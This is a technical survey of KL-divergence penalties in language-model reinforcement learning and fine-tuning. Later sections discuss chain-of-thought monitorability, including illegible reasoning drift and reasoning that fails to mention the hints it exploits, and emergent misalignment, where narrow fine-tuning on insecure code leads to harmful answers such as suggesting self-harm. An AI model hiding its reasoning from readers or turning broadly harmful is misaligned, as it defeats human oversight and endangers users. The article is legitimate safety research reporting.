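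GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the effect of a given β depends on how hard the problem is. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p rather than the pass rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the policy solves a problem half the time and about 10 when it solves the problem 1% of the time. At the same β, the penalty is therefore about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder problem. Because the rescaling is nonlinear, subtracting the penalty from the reward beforehand also changes the objective. Training collapsed for all three models tested when GRPO subtracted the penalty first.

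The usual KL estimator has a less obvious effect when it is part of the loss. For a token with probability π under the policy and π_ref under the reference, its gradient is

(1 − π_ref/π) × the gradient of log π.

The first part averages to zero over tokens drawn from the current policy, leaving the gradient of the forward KL. The penalty in a GRPO run described as using reverse KL may therefore follow the forward KL gradient at each token, though only at points in the text that the policy reaches.

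This gradient can also become very large. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, the weight in front of the gradient is −99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such weights. DeepSeek's correction multiplies the estimator by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. If the policy hasn't changed since sampling, the weight becomes log(π/π_ref), or −4.6 in this example.

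*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same mismatch. Its method combines a corrected KL term with a reference updated during training, and it beat DAPO, which has no KL term, by up to 6 percentage points on competition problems. But the method also changes how the algorithm handles old samples, so the gain may not come from the penalty.

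### What developers do now

Leading open-weight developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes training on mathematics, science, programming and tool use with a version of GRPO. It says that the team removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement," but does not compare results with and without the term. Lambert's lecture reports that Moonshot AI also trains its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, without a KL penalty or a reference policy.

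DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in V3.2 but varied its strength by domain. It found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics. V3.2 learned reasoning, agent tasks and general assistance in a single stage of reinforcement learning, so using one penalty strength for all three would have been a compromise.

Limited memory can also be a reason to drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and mathematics problems without a reference model, because its two H100 processors did not have enough memory for both the reference model and the policy.

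Lambert and colleagues tested a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0). Training was unstable on tasks of more than 10 turns but not on tasks of fewer than 5.

Lambert attributes such failures mainly to a different kind of drift. Developers often generate outputs with one program and update the model with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. The policy may also have changed between generating a sample and being trained on it. GLM-5's training therefore ignores any token whose probabilities in the two programs differ by more than a factor of two. This limits the mismatch within each update but doesn't keep the policy near its starting point, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

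A "KL penalty" in a recent recipe may serve the same purpose. *Target Policy Optimization* describes GRPO experiments on small models trained from scratch, which had no earlier model to anchor to. The penalty (β = 0.04) was toward the policy that had just generated the samples. When reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, removing this penalty made errors increase during training.

GLM-5's developers dropped the original anchor from reasoning training but needed a substitute later. They trained the model in several stages and found that each new objective could erode abilities from earlier ones. In a final stage, they used checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers, and replaced each token's reward-based score with

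log( π_teacher / π ).

The average of this quantity over the policy's own outputs is −KL(π || π_teacher). The last stage therefore maximizes the kind of term that the reasoning stage had removed, with no task reward alongside it. The teachers had already been trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the anchor preserved what that training had added instead of restricting it.

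### When the reference is weak

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) studied when an anchor blocks improvement. It reduced planning to finding a route through a network of 100 points, where each point had a 15% chance of linking to any other. A small transformer first learned to imitate random routes between some pairs of points. It then trained by reinforcement learning on the same pairs, with a reward of 1 for each valid route, and was tested on new pairs.

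Without a penalty, the model learned to find a valid route for every training pair. The number of different routes it gave kept falling after that, until it gave only one for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs eventually declined. A KL penalty preserved variety and reduced this overfitting, but it also limited accuracy on the training pairs and the possible gains on new ones. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy further.

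They prove that, where training settles, the probability of each possible next step is either zero or proportional to

its probability under the reference × exp( chance of success after that step / β ).

Suppose β is 0.2 and only one choice at the last step leads to the goal. Training can multiply the odds of that choice by e^5, or about 148. If the reference makes the right choice half the time, the policy makes it 99% of the time, but if the reference makes it once in a thousand attempts, the policy makes it only 13% of the time.

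A weak reference does even more harm at earlier steps. If the policy will get the last step right only 13% of the time, a correct step before it adds only 0.13 to the expected reward, so the odds of taking that step rise by a factor of just 1.9. If the reference took it once in a thousand attempts, its probability is still only about 0.2%. With the capable reference, the probability of the correct earlier step also reaches 99%.

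Wang, Shen and colleagues call the penalty a double-edged sword because it preserves variety and helps the policy generalize when the reference is already capable, but can hinder learning when the reference is weak. They suggest that this explains why other researchers disagree about the penalty's value. The theorem gives good support to the claim that the effect depends on the reference, but their main experiments varied only β and started from one model, so they did not compare a weak reference with a strong one.

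### Success over several attempts

A policy can improve on its first attempt and still become worse at finding an answer in many attempts. To measure this, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over the problems in the test.

Suppose a test has two problems and the reference policy solves each in 20% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. After training, the policy always solves the first problem and never solves the second, which raises pass@1 to 50% but lowers pass@16 to 50%.

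Even pass@k doesn't distinguish one successful method from several. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of tasks with more than one correct solution. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. In MathIR, the model solves an equation by choosing operations from a menu, and in PantryPlan it picks ingredients that meet nutritional targets. The paper measures variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

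One study trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with KL penalties toward the initial policy, with β from 0.001 to 0.3. It compared these runs with replay, a method that stores one example of each correct solution the policy discovers and keeps training on all of them equally. The table gives the results for the strongest penalty.

| Task and method | pass@8 | Variety among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MathIR, KL penalty | 20.7% | 9.9% |
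| MathIR, replay | 81.6% | 3.9% |
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 82.5% | 93.1% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 79.7% | 55.7% |

The penalty worked well for PantryPlan, where the initial policy already had a variety of 91%. For MathIR, it preserved a little more variety than replay did, but the policy solved far fewer problems. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. At β = 0.3, training can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e^(1/0.3), or about 28. A solution that the reference policy produces once in a thousand attempts could then rise to only about 2.7%, or a pass@8 of about 20%. The initial policy's success rate may have been different, but the penalty would limit any rare solution in a similar way.

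The comparison doesn't show how much of MathIR's low score came from the penalty, because replay adds a new source of training instead of simply removing the anchor. A β of 0.3 is also high for reasoning models. But the two tasks show that the same reference can be a good standard for one kind of problem and a poor one for another.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares training with and without a penalty on three pretrained Qwen3 models. Its own method, the future-KL penalty, penalizes each token for its own divergence and that of every later token. The table shows pass@16 averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

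| Model | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, usual penalty | Future-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| 4 billion | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 30 billion | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

With the usual penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model did better on all six benchmarks and the 30-billion-parameter model did worse on all six. The strength of the reference does not seem to be the deciding factor, since the larger model scored higher before training and should then have benefited more. The larger model did benefit from the future-KL penalty, so a poor result with a KL penalty may be due to how the code computes it. The published margins of error cover the sampling of answers, not differences between training runs, so some of the gaps could be chance.

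All nine of these trained models had a higher average pass@16 than the model they started from. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always lower pass@k, whether or not it uses a penalty.

### Forgetting and the direction of the divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, did find a decline, and the usual penalty did not stop it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using problems from the Bird collection. They then tested it on Bird, on a different set of queries called Spider, and on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training.

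The alternative is a forward KL term that applies only to problems the model can already solve. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. If it succeeds at least six times, the problem goes into a preservation set, and the policy is trained to keep assigning high probability to a correct answer from the original model. The remaining problems have a reward but no penalty. Because the preservation answers are collected beforehand, the reference model doesn't have to run during training.

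| Training method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on solved problems | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL limited the loss in pass@16 about equally well. They differed greatly on tasks outside the training data. The model lost more of its mathematical ability with reverse KL than with no penalty, while forward KL preserved that ability completely.

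Suppose the reference uses some method in 10% of its answers. Cutting that share to one in a million adds only about 0.11 nats to the reverse KL but 1.06 nats to the forward KL. This explains why the reverse penalty preserves variety poorly, but not why mathematical ability fell more with it than without it. Neither penalty was computed on mathematics problems, so each affected mathematical ability only through parameters that both tasks share.

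The experiment also changed more than the KL direction. The forward term trained the model on correct answers to problems it had mastered and did not constrain it on hard ones, which is a sensible approach regardless of KL direction. The reverse penalty had a low coefficient of 0.01 because values above 0.02 prevented the model from learning as well as it did with DAPO.

The choice of problems mattered. Applying the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two policies symmetrically, to every problem instead of only the solved ones raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, slightly above the untrained model. But accuracy on one attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. Here too, a penalty that preserves everything, including mistakes, slows correction.

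Results from training on mathematics differed by model. For Llama, average pass@k fell from 55.1% to 51.8% without a penalty, 49.6% with reverse KL and 54.4% with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 65.4% to 67.7% without a penalty, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL. The Qwen3 models in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also improved, but reverse KL did better than forward KL in a comparison on the smallest model. That comparison did not separate solved from unsolved problems, as Li, Zhou and colleagues had done, so the advantage of forward KL may depend on restricting it to solved problems.

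### Why a model without a penalty still writes language

In 2019, GPT-2 produced gibberish when OpenAI trained it without a KL penalty. Reasoning models trained without one usually still write coherent text, partly because their reward is different. A string of enthusiastic words can get a high score from a review classifier, but it rarely leads to the right answer to an equation.

The model also learns from its own samples. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, each update in the basic form of reinforcement learning is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the correct outputs the model has just produced. Those outputs were already fairly likely, so learning from them requires less change than learning from someone else's.

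If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, a policy that always solves it can have a KL divergence from the reference of only log 5, or 1.6 nats, by keeping the reference's correct answers in their original proportions. A policy that instead always reproduces a teacher's solution, which the reference would write once in a million attempts, is also always correct but has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

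Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call this tendency RL's Razor. According to Lambert's lecture, they compared models trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning that performed equally well on a new task. The RL models had moved less from the original and kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting closely followed KL(original || trained), measured on the new task's data, with an R² of 0.96. They then varied the source of the training data and the use of negative examples separately. Learning from the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference, and lowering the probability of wrong answers had no noticeable effect.

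Lambert also cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate streets using directions such as north and east. On a test that used left and right instead, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

These findings are compatible with the success of the forward KL, even though supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a forward KL. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the divergence from the new training data, which draws the model away from its old behavior, whereas Li, Zhou and colleagues' term minimizes the divergence from the original model.

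The implicit anchor tends to keep a policy near the reference but does not guarantee that it stays there. GPT-2 was also learning from its own samples when it drifted into gibberish. Nothing in the unpenalized objective pulls a policy back once it has moved. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained for about a million episodes at β = 0. Its divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. He considers this pattern healthy, but other runs have ended badly.

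d'Aliberti and colleagues report a particularly severe case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MathIR with MaxRL, a method that gives extra weight to rare successes, and no KL penalty. The model's pass@8 rose from 22.7% to 36.5%, then fell to zero and stayed there. At the end, none of 4,096 sampled answers was correct, even though the checker was exact. With replay added, the same setup reached 74.4%. This was a single pair of runs, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is.

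Training a model on its own samples can also reduce variety instead of protecting it. A solution with a small early lead turns up more often, so training reinforces it more often, and the lead grows. Rewards don't correct this when the solutions are equally good. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. In one set of programming tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward.

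Staying close to the start is also no protection against faults, such as cheats, that were already common there.

### Limits that remain without a penalty

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it mostly improves reliability, an effect called sharpening, then dropping the penalty removes one limit but leaves the policy largely confined to what the reference could already do.

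Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested sharpening on its own by rewarding a model for writing text that its original version considered likely. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% at its best point in training but ended at 19.6%. The reward favored very short answers because shorter texts are more probable. Rewarding correct answers instead gave a stable 66.9%, and its advantage was more consistent with a stronger model and harder competition problems. When they combined the two rewards, a lower β, which gives correctness more weight, made results better and more stable.

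The task reward therefore has an effect that greater confidence alone does not. But Mittal and colleagues measured single-attempt accuracy, which can rise a great deal without any new ability. Even a large gain in pass@16 does not prove that the model has learned to solve new problems. If training raises a solution's frequency from one in a thousand attempts to one in ten, pass@16 rises from 1.6% to 81%, although the starting model could already find the solution.

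In Wang, Shen and colleagues' network, the policy discovered valid routes that were missing from its supervised examples, learned from those routes, and improved on pairs of points it had never trained on. However, each new route had to appear in the policy's own samples before the policy could learn from it. On the Bird queries, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the two methods without a penalty levelled off at about 75% by 256 attempts, a score the untrained model had reached with 16.

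## Readable reasoning: whether an anchor keeps a model's written thoughts in human language

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. The model can build on earlier steps as it writes later ones, and people can read the steps before the model acts. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes such reading as one of the few practical tools for overseeing capable AI systems.

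When a rule checks only the final answer, the reward does not depend on whether people can follow the reasoning. Similarly, in its 2019 style tasks, OpenAI made the KL penalty part of the task definition because labelers were not asked to judge coherence. Readable reasoning tests whether the penalty can still preserve a quality that the reward does not measure.

Some models' written reasoning already shows signs of drifting from ordinary language. OpenAI's o3 model scattered words such as "vantage" and "marinade" through its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a milder example from a Claude model: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge.

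### What the penalty should do in theory

At the optimum, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, at every positive β. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this applies to every chain of thought z that leads to a correct one:

π_opt(z | correct) = π_ref(z | correct).

Among responses with correct answers, the optimal policy's reasoning therefore follows the same distribution as the reference's. If the reference writes readably, even a tiny penalty should keep the reasoning readable, with almost no loss of accuracy.

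Training may not reach that optimum, though, as Li, Zheng and colleagues found with very weak penalties.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an example of a weak anchor. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a KL coefficient of 0.001. The model's reasoning still became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought.

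DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, to leave room for exploration over thousands of steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. By the formula for reference resets, 26 completed rounds at β = 0.001 are equivalent to one round at β ≈ 0.00004 with the original reference.

Even a penalty toward a fixed reference might have allowed the mixing. The pretrained model had learned from text in both languages, and bilingual people also switch between them, so Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether language mixing counts as drift away from human language. Text that stays close to the reference may still be unreadable to someone who knows only English.

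### Legibility in released models

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1, or trained to imitate its outputs. Jose divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility.

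All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegible passages, usually late in the reasoning, and then returned to ordinary language for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a pretrained model with R1, almost never wrote them. To find out whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%. The cut also removed any sensible steps that came later, so the test can't establish that the illegible text itself helped. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each question, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness.

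The R1 results have not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code on a copy of R1 hosted by a different company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to about 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The new copy also gave fewer wrong answers (29% instead of 40%), which suggests that the original host had set the model up badly. This convinced Jose, who agreed that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but isn't confident.

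Even with perfect hosting, a comparison of released models could not isolate the effect of the KL term, because the models differ in pretraining, example data, rewards and training length. Claude's legible reasoning could come from any of these.

The results also depend on what counts as legible, because a trace can be grammatical but of little use to a reader who needs help with the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models progressively longer parts of a reasoning trace and measured how much their accuracy improved. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly on this measure.

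### Varying the coefficient

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a Fall 2025 project from SPAR, a mentored AI safety research program, tested this more directly. The team used GRPO, mostly on grade-school mathematics, to train 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from R1. They tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the negatives of these values, which reward the policy for moving away from the reference. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, and the number of tokens the model was supposed to use. Grok 4 Fast rated readability from 0 to 100.

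With a negative KL coefficient, which rewards divergence from the reference, models often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. This punctuation is very unlikely under the reference, so it increases the reward without changing the answer. But at a temperature of 0.3, even a coefficient of −0.05 often left the text fully legible after two passes through the training data.

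Temperature had a clearer effect. At 1.5, with a small bonus for variety, several runs kept or improved their accuracy while nonsense tokens spread through the text. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus eliminated most of the nonsense. In a longer run on a broader set of problems, nonsense appeared at 1.5 even without the bonus. In nearly all cases, the steps needed for the answer still appeared in plain language among the nonsense.

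For the KL runs, the team charted accuracy and how well the model could avoid the word "determine" when told to. Adding the KL term to the reward as well as the loss made the model slightly more accurate but worse at avoiding the word. Neither measure gives the size of the effect on readability. Repeating a run that had drifted without a penalty, this time with a positive one, would best answer the question, but the study reports no such comparison. The models were also small and had started by imitating R1's reasoning, which DeepSeek had already made more readable.

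### Why reasoning drifts

The simplest explanation for why a model's written reasoning drifts away from human language is that nothing rewards a human style. Sullivan and Koller prove that a policy trained only on final answers can drift arbitrarily far without losing reward, because it can put the right answer after any text at all. Supervised fine-tuning limits the drift because it ties the model to a fixed set of examples. The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible, and a model that learns from its own samples tends to stay near its starting point.

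They suspect that drift occurs when a task requires behavior the model doesn't already have. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, separately with reinforcement learning (DAPO) and supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds each. Other models read part of the reasoning, without the problem, and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, which could hardly solve the problems before training, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

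Llama and Gemma models trained with different seeds also had more trouble following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. But only three models were tested, and the supervised versions had trained on written-out solutions, which directly taught them to write readable reasoning.

Unusual language may also be useful because it packs more reasoning into fewer tokens. QwQ's loss of accuracy fits this explanation, but the lack of correlation between legibility and correctness does not. The SPAR team tried to produce compressed reasoning by rewarding responses close to a set length, and failed. With a budget of 50 tokens, a model learned to write exactly 50 tokens but did almost no useful work in them. When the team gradually lowered the budget, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to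 47%, but the reasoning was still generally legible.

Drift may also be a symptom of flawed training, such as too high a temperature. In that case the strange text has no function, and a better setup would remove it. Strange text can also have causes outside training, as in the R1 episode, where a hosting fault produced text that looked much like a training effect.

An anchor's effect should depend on which explanation is right. If the drift is aimless or comes from unstable training, a KL penalty should prevent much of it with little loss of accuracy. If the strange language helps the model reach correct answers, the penalty would keep the reasoning readable only by lowering accuracy.

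Sullivan and Koller argue that the loss is unavoidable. They prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit permits a higher reward. But they measure drift as KL(human || policy), the reverse of the penalty, and they count answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time. A policy that always solves it never makes their mistakes, so it has infinite drift by this measure even if it copies their correct solutions word for word. In the penalty's direction, the same policy is log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, from people. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a standard KL penalty must trade readability for accuracy.

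Their argument is stronger for problems that people rarely solve. If the usual human reasoning leads to a wrong answer, a policy that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly has changed what the words mean. They have not yet tested their theorem in experiments.

### Three remedies

Anchoring the whole output to the reference is the most general remedy, because nobody has to define readability. But it also preserves the reference's other traits, and a penalty strong enough to control the wording may slow learning on hard problems. The choice of reference matters as much as the penalty coefficient β. Before training R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite the rest, which people then checked. Fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions gave R1 a more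 readable starting point.

That did not fully solve the problem, so DeepSeek also rewarded readable language directly. It added to the reward

number of words in the target language / total number of words,

counted over the chain of thought. To test this, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the extra reward. Without it, language consistency gradually deteriorated. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly. This small cost is some evidence against the idea that mixing languages was doing important work.

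The direct reward is also much stronger than a weak anchor. If a fifth of the words are in the wrong language, the model loses 0.2 points. At β = 0.001, a KL penalty would be that large only at a divergence of 200 nats. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards but not the KL term. However, the direct reward measures only one aspect of readability, so a meaningless string of English words would get full marks.

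Anwar and colleagues propose to anchor something narrower. The KL divergence of a whole output splits into two parts:

KL(π || π_ref) = KL of the reasoning + average KL of the answer given the reasoning.

The first part of the penalty restrains the reasoning the model writes, and the second restrains what the model does after writing it, which helps keep the meaning of the words fixed. Suppose the reference answers 15 only once in a thousand times after writing "so the total is 12". A policy that always answers 15 after those words adds 6.9 nats to the second part, even if its reasoning looks ordinary.

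The method constrains only the distribution of answers given the reasoning, and it uses the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. If it constrained the overall distribution of answers, the model could develop a private code in which familiar words lead to different answers while the mix of answers stays the same. The method also rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict.

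They tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training the model to reason more briefly. GPT-5.6-Luna scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for whether it included every necessary step. On science questions, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

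The damage in this test came from brevity rather than strange language, and the compression results don't separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of rewarding informative reasoning. The method also leaves the model free to choose its words, and the anchor doesn't discourage nonsense if the reference can already answer correctly after reading it.

### Readable but not faithful

Reasoning is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. A model can write a plausible explanation because such explanations are common in its training data, even if something else determined the answer. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' decisions auditable, summarizes several findings of this kind. Turpin and colleagues found that explanations can misreport what influenced an answer. Lanham and colleagues found that answers often stay the same when researchers cut short or corrupt the reasoning.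 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually don't mention the hints they exploit.

Anwar and colleagues also measured how often reasoning affects the answer. They sampled continuations from successive points in each chain of thought and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before they trained GPT-OSS-120B, only 42% of its chains on GPQA Diamond contained such a passage. The other chains may still have had smaller effects, or their answers may have been nearly settled from the start.

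The style of written reasoning is related to its substance. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), traces that scored well on measures of verifiability and causal importance were also more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations. But a KL penalty on the reasoning rewards only resemblance to the reference policy's text, and in UK AISI's programming runs it made the reasoning less faithful.

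Applying the KL penalty to the answer, given the reasoning, doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful either. If the reference policy already gives the same answer regardless of the reasoning it has written, a policy that also gives that answer regardless of its reasoning has no divergence from the reference on the answer.

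## Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data: anchoring to an already aligned model

Training a language model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) describes one that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. This is a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer could produce a broadly misaligned model from data that looks only slightly wrong.

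Emergent misalignment varies a lot with the model and the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but training on insecure code consistently caused it in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice caused it in all 12 models tested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave worse answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

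A KL penalty is an obvious defense, but this is supervised fine-tuning, so there is no reward to subtract it from. Developers add it to the imitation loss instead:

loss = average of −log π(y) over the example answers + coefficient × KL divergence from the reference.

The reference here is an assistant that has already gone through safety training. Anchoring to it preserves behavior a developer chose, whereas a purely pretrained reference mostly imitates human-written text.

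### What the penalty prevented

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistants with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. They also tested the models on new questions from the training subject, because they wanted a defense that left the narrow behavior in place. Someone might want to keep that behavior. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model that writes convincing bad medical advice could help test medical students.

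The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the smaller model, with the coefficient at 0.1.

| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Training subject, no penalty | Training subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
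| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misalignment on unrelated questions but also removed 31% to 62% of the behavior the data was meant to teach. The larger model showed a similar pattern. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The penalty applied only to the training examples, so the loss did not include the unrelated questions. It presumably protected the model's answers to those questions indirectly, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer and the penalty made training change those parameters less.

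The KL penalty separated the narrow behavior from the broader misalignment better with insecure code than with medical advice. With insecure code, a coefficient of 0.03 removed 87% of the misalignment on unrelated questions and left the narrow behavior almost unchanged, at 50.2%. With medical advice, the same coefficient removed only 48% of the misalignment. A coefficient of 0.3 removed all of it but also reduced the narrow behavior from 51.7% to 6.6%.

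Two other defenses reduced misalignment slightly more than the KL penalty. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training, so that the parameters don't have to shift that way to fit the data. It removed 96.6% of the misalignment on average, but also weakened the narrow behavior on three of the four datasets. The other mixes in 5% of harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the aligned model does. It removed 94.3% and kept the narrow behavior intact, but the resulting models gave more incoherent answers than models trained with the KL penalty.

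### A harmless task that the penalty blocked

The team built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning, to test whether the defenses also obstruct legitimate learning. In one version, + means multiply and × means add. The expression (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 normally equals 10. Under the new rules, 4 + 2 is 8, 4 ÷ 2 is still 2, and 8 × 2 is 10, so subtracting the final 2 gives 8.

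Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three versions with changed operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. None of the other defenses had this effect. On problems with ordinary operators, the penalized model scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% for the unpenalized one.

Flawed code and swapped operators both depart from what the aligned assistant would write, so a KL coefficient large enough to block one can also block the other.

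The mathematics doesn't explain such a complete failure, though. Suppose every training example contains a step that the reference would write once in a million times. With a coefficient of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model writes that step about 69% of the time under the reverse KL, or 91% under the forward KL. Even under the reverse KL, a solution with three such steps should be correct about a third of the time. Training may have ended before reaching the optimum, or the code may have weighted the penalty more heavily than the coefficient suggests, for instance by summing it over tokens while averaging the imitation loss.

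The penalty did not hinder learning on a second unfamiliar task, answering reading questions in Faroese. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none correctly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. Perhaps the reference model had no strong predictions in Faroese for the training data to contradict, whereas it gave nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how much the penalty would impede real tasks.

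They also ran a small reinforcement learning test on grade-school mathematics. The model's accuracy was 66.3% before training. It rose to 90.7% without a KL penalty and to 87.7% with β at 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with β at 1.

### After the penalty ends

The protection may not last if someone trains the model further. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the misalignment returned after minimal training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that this happens because general misalignment requires a smaller change to the parameters than misalignment in one narrow area and is a more stable solution.

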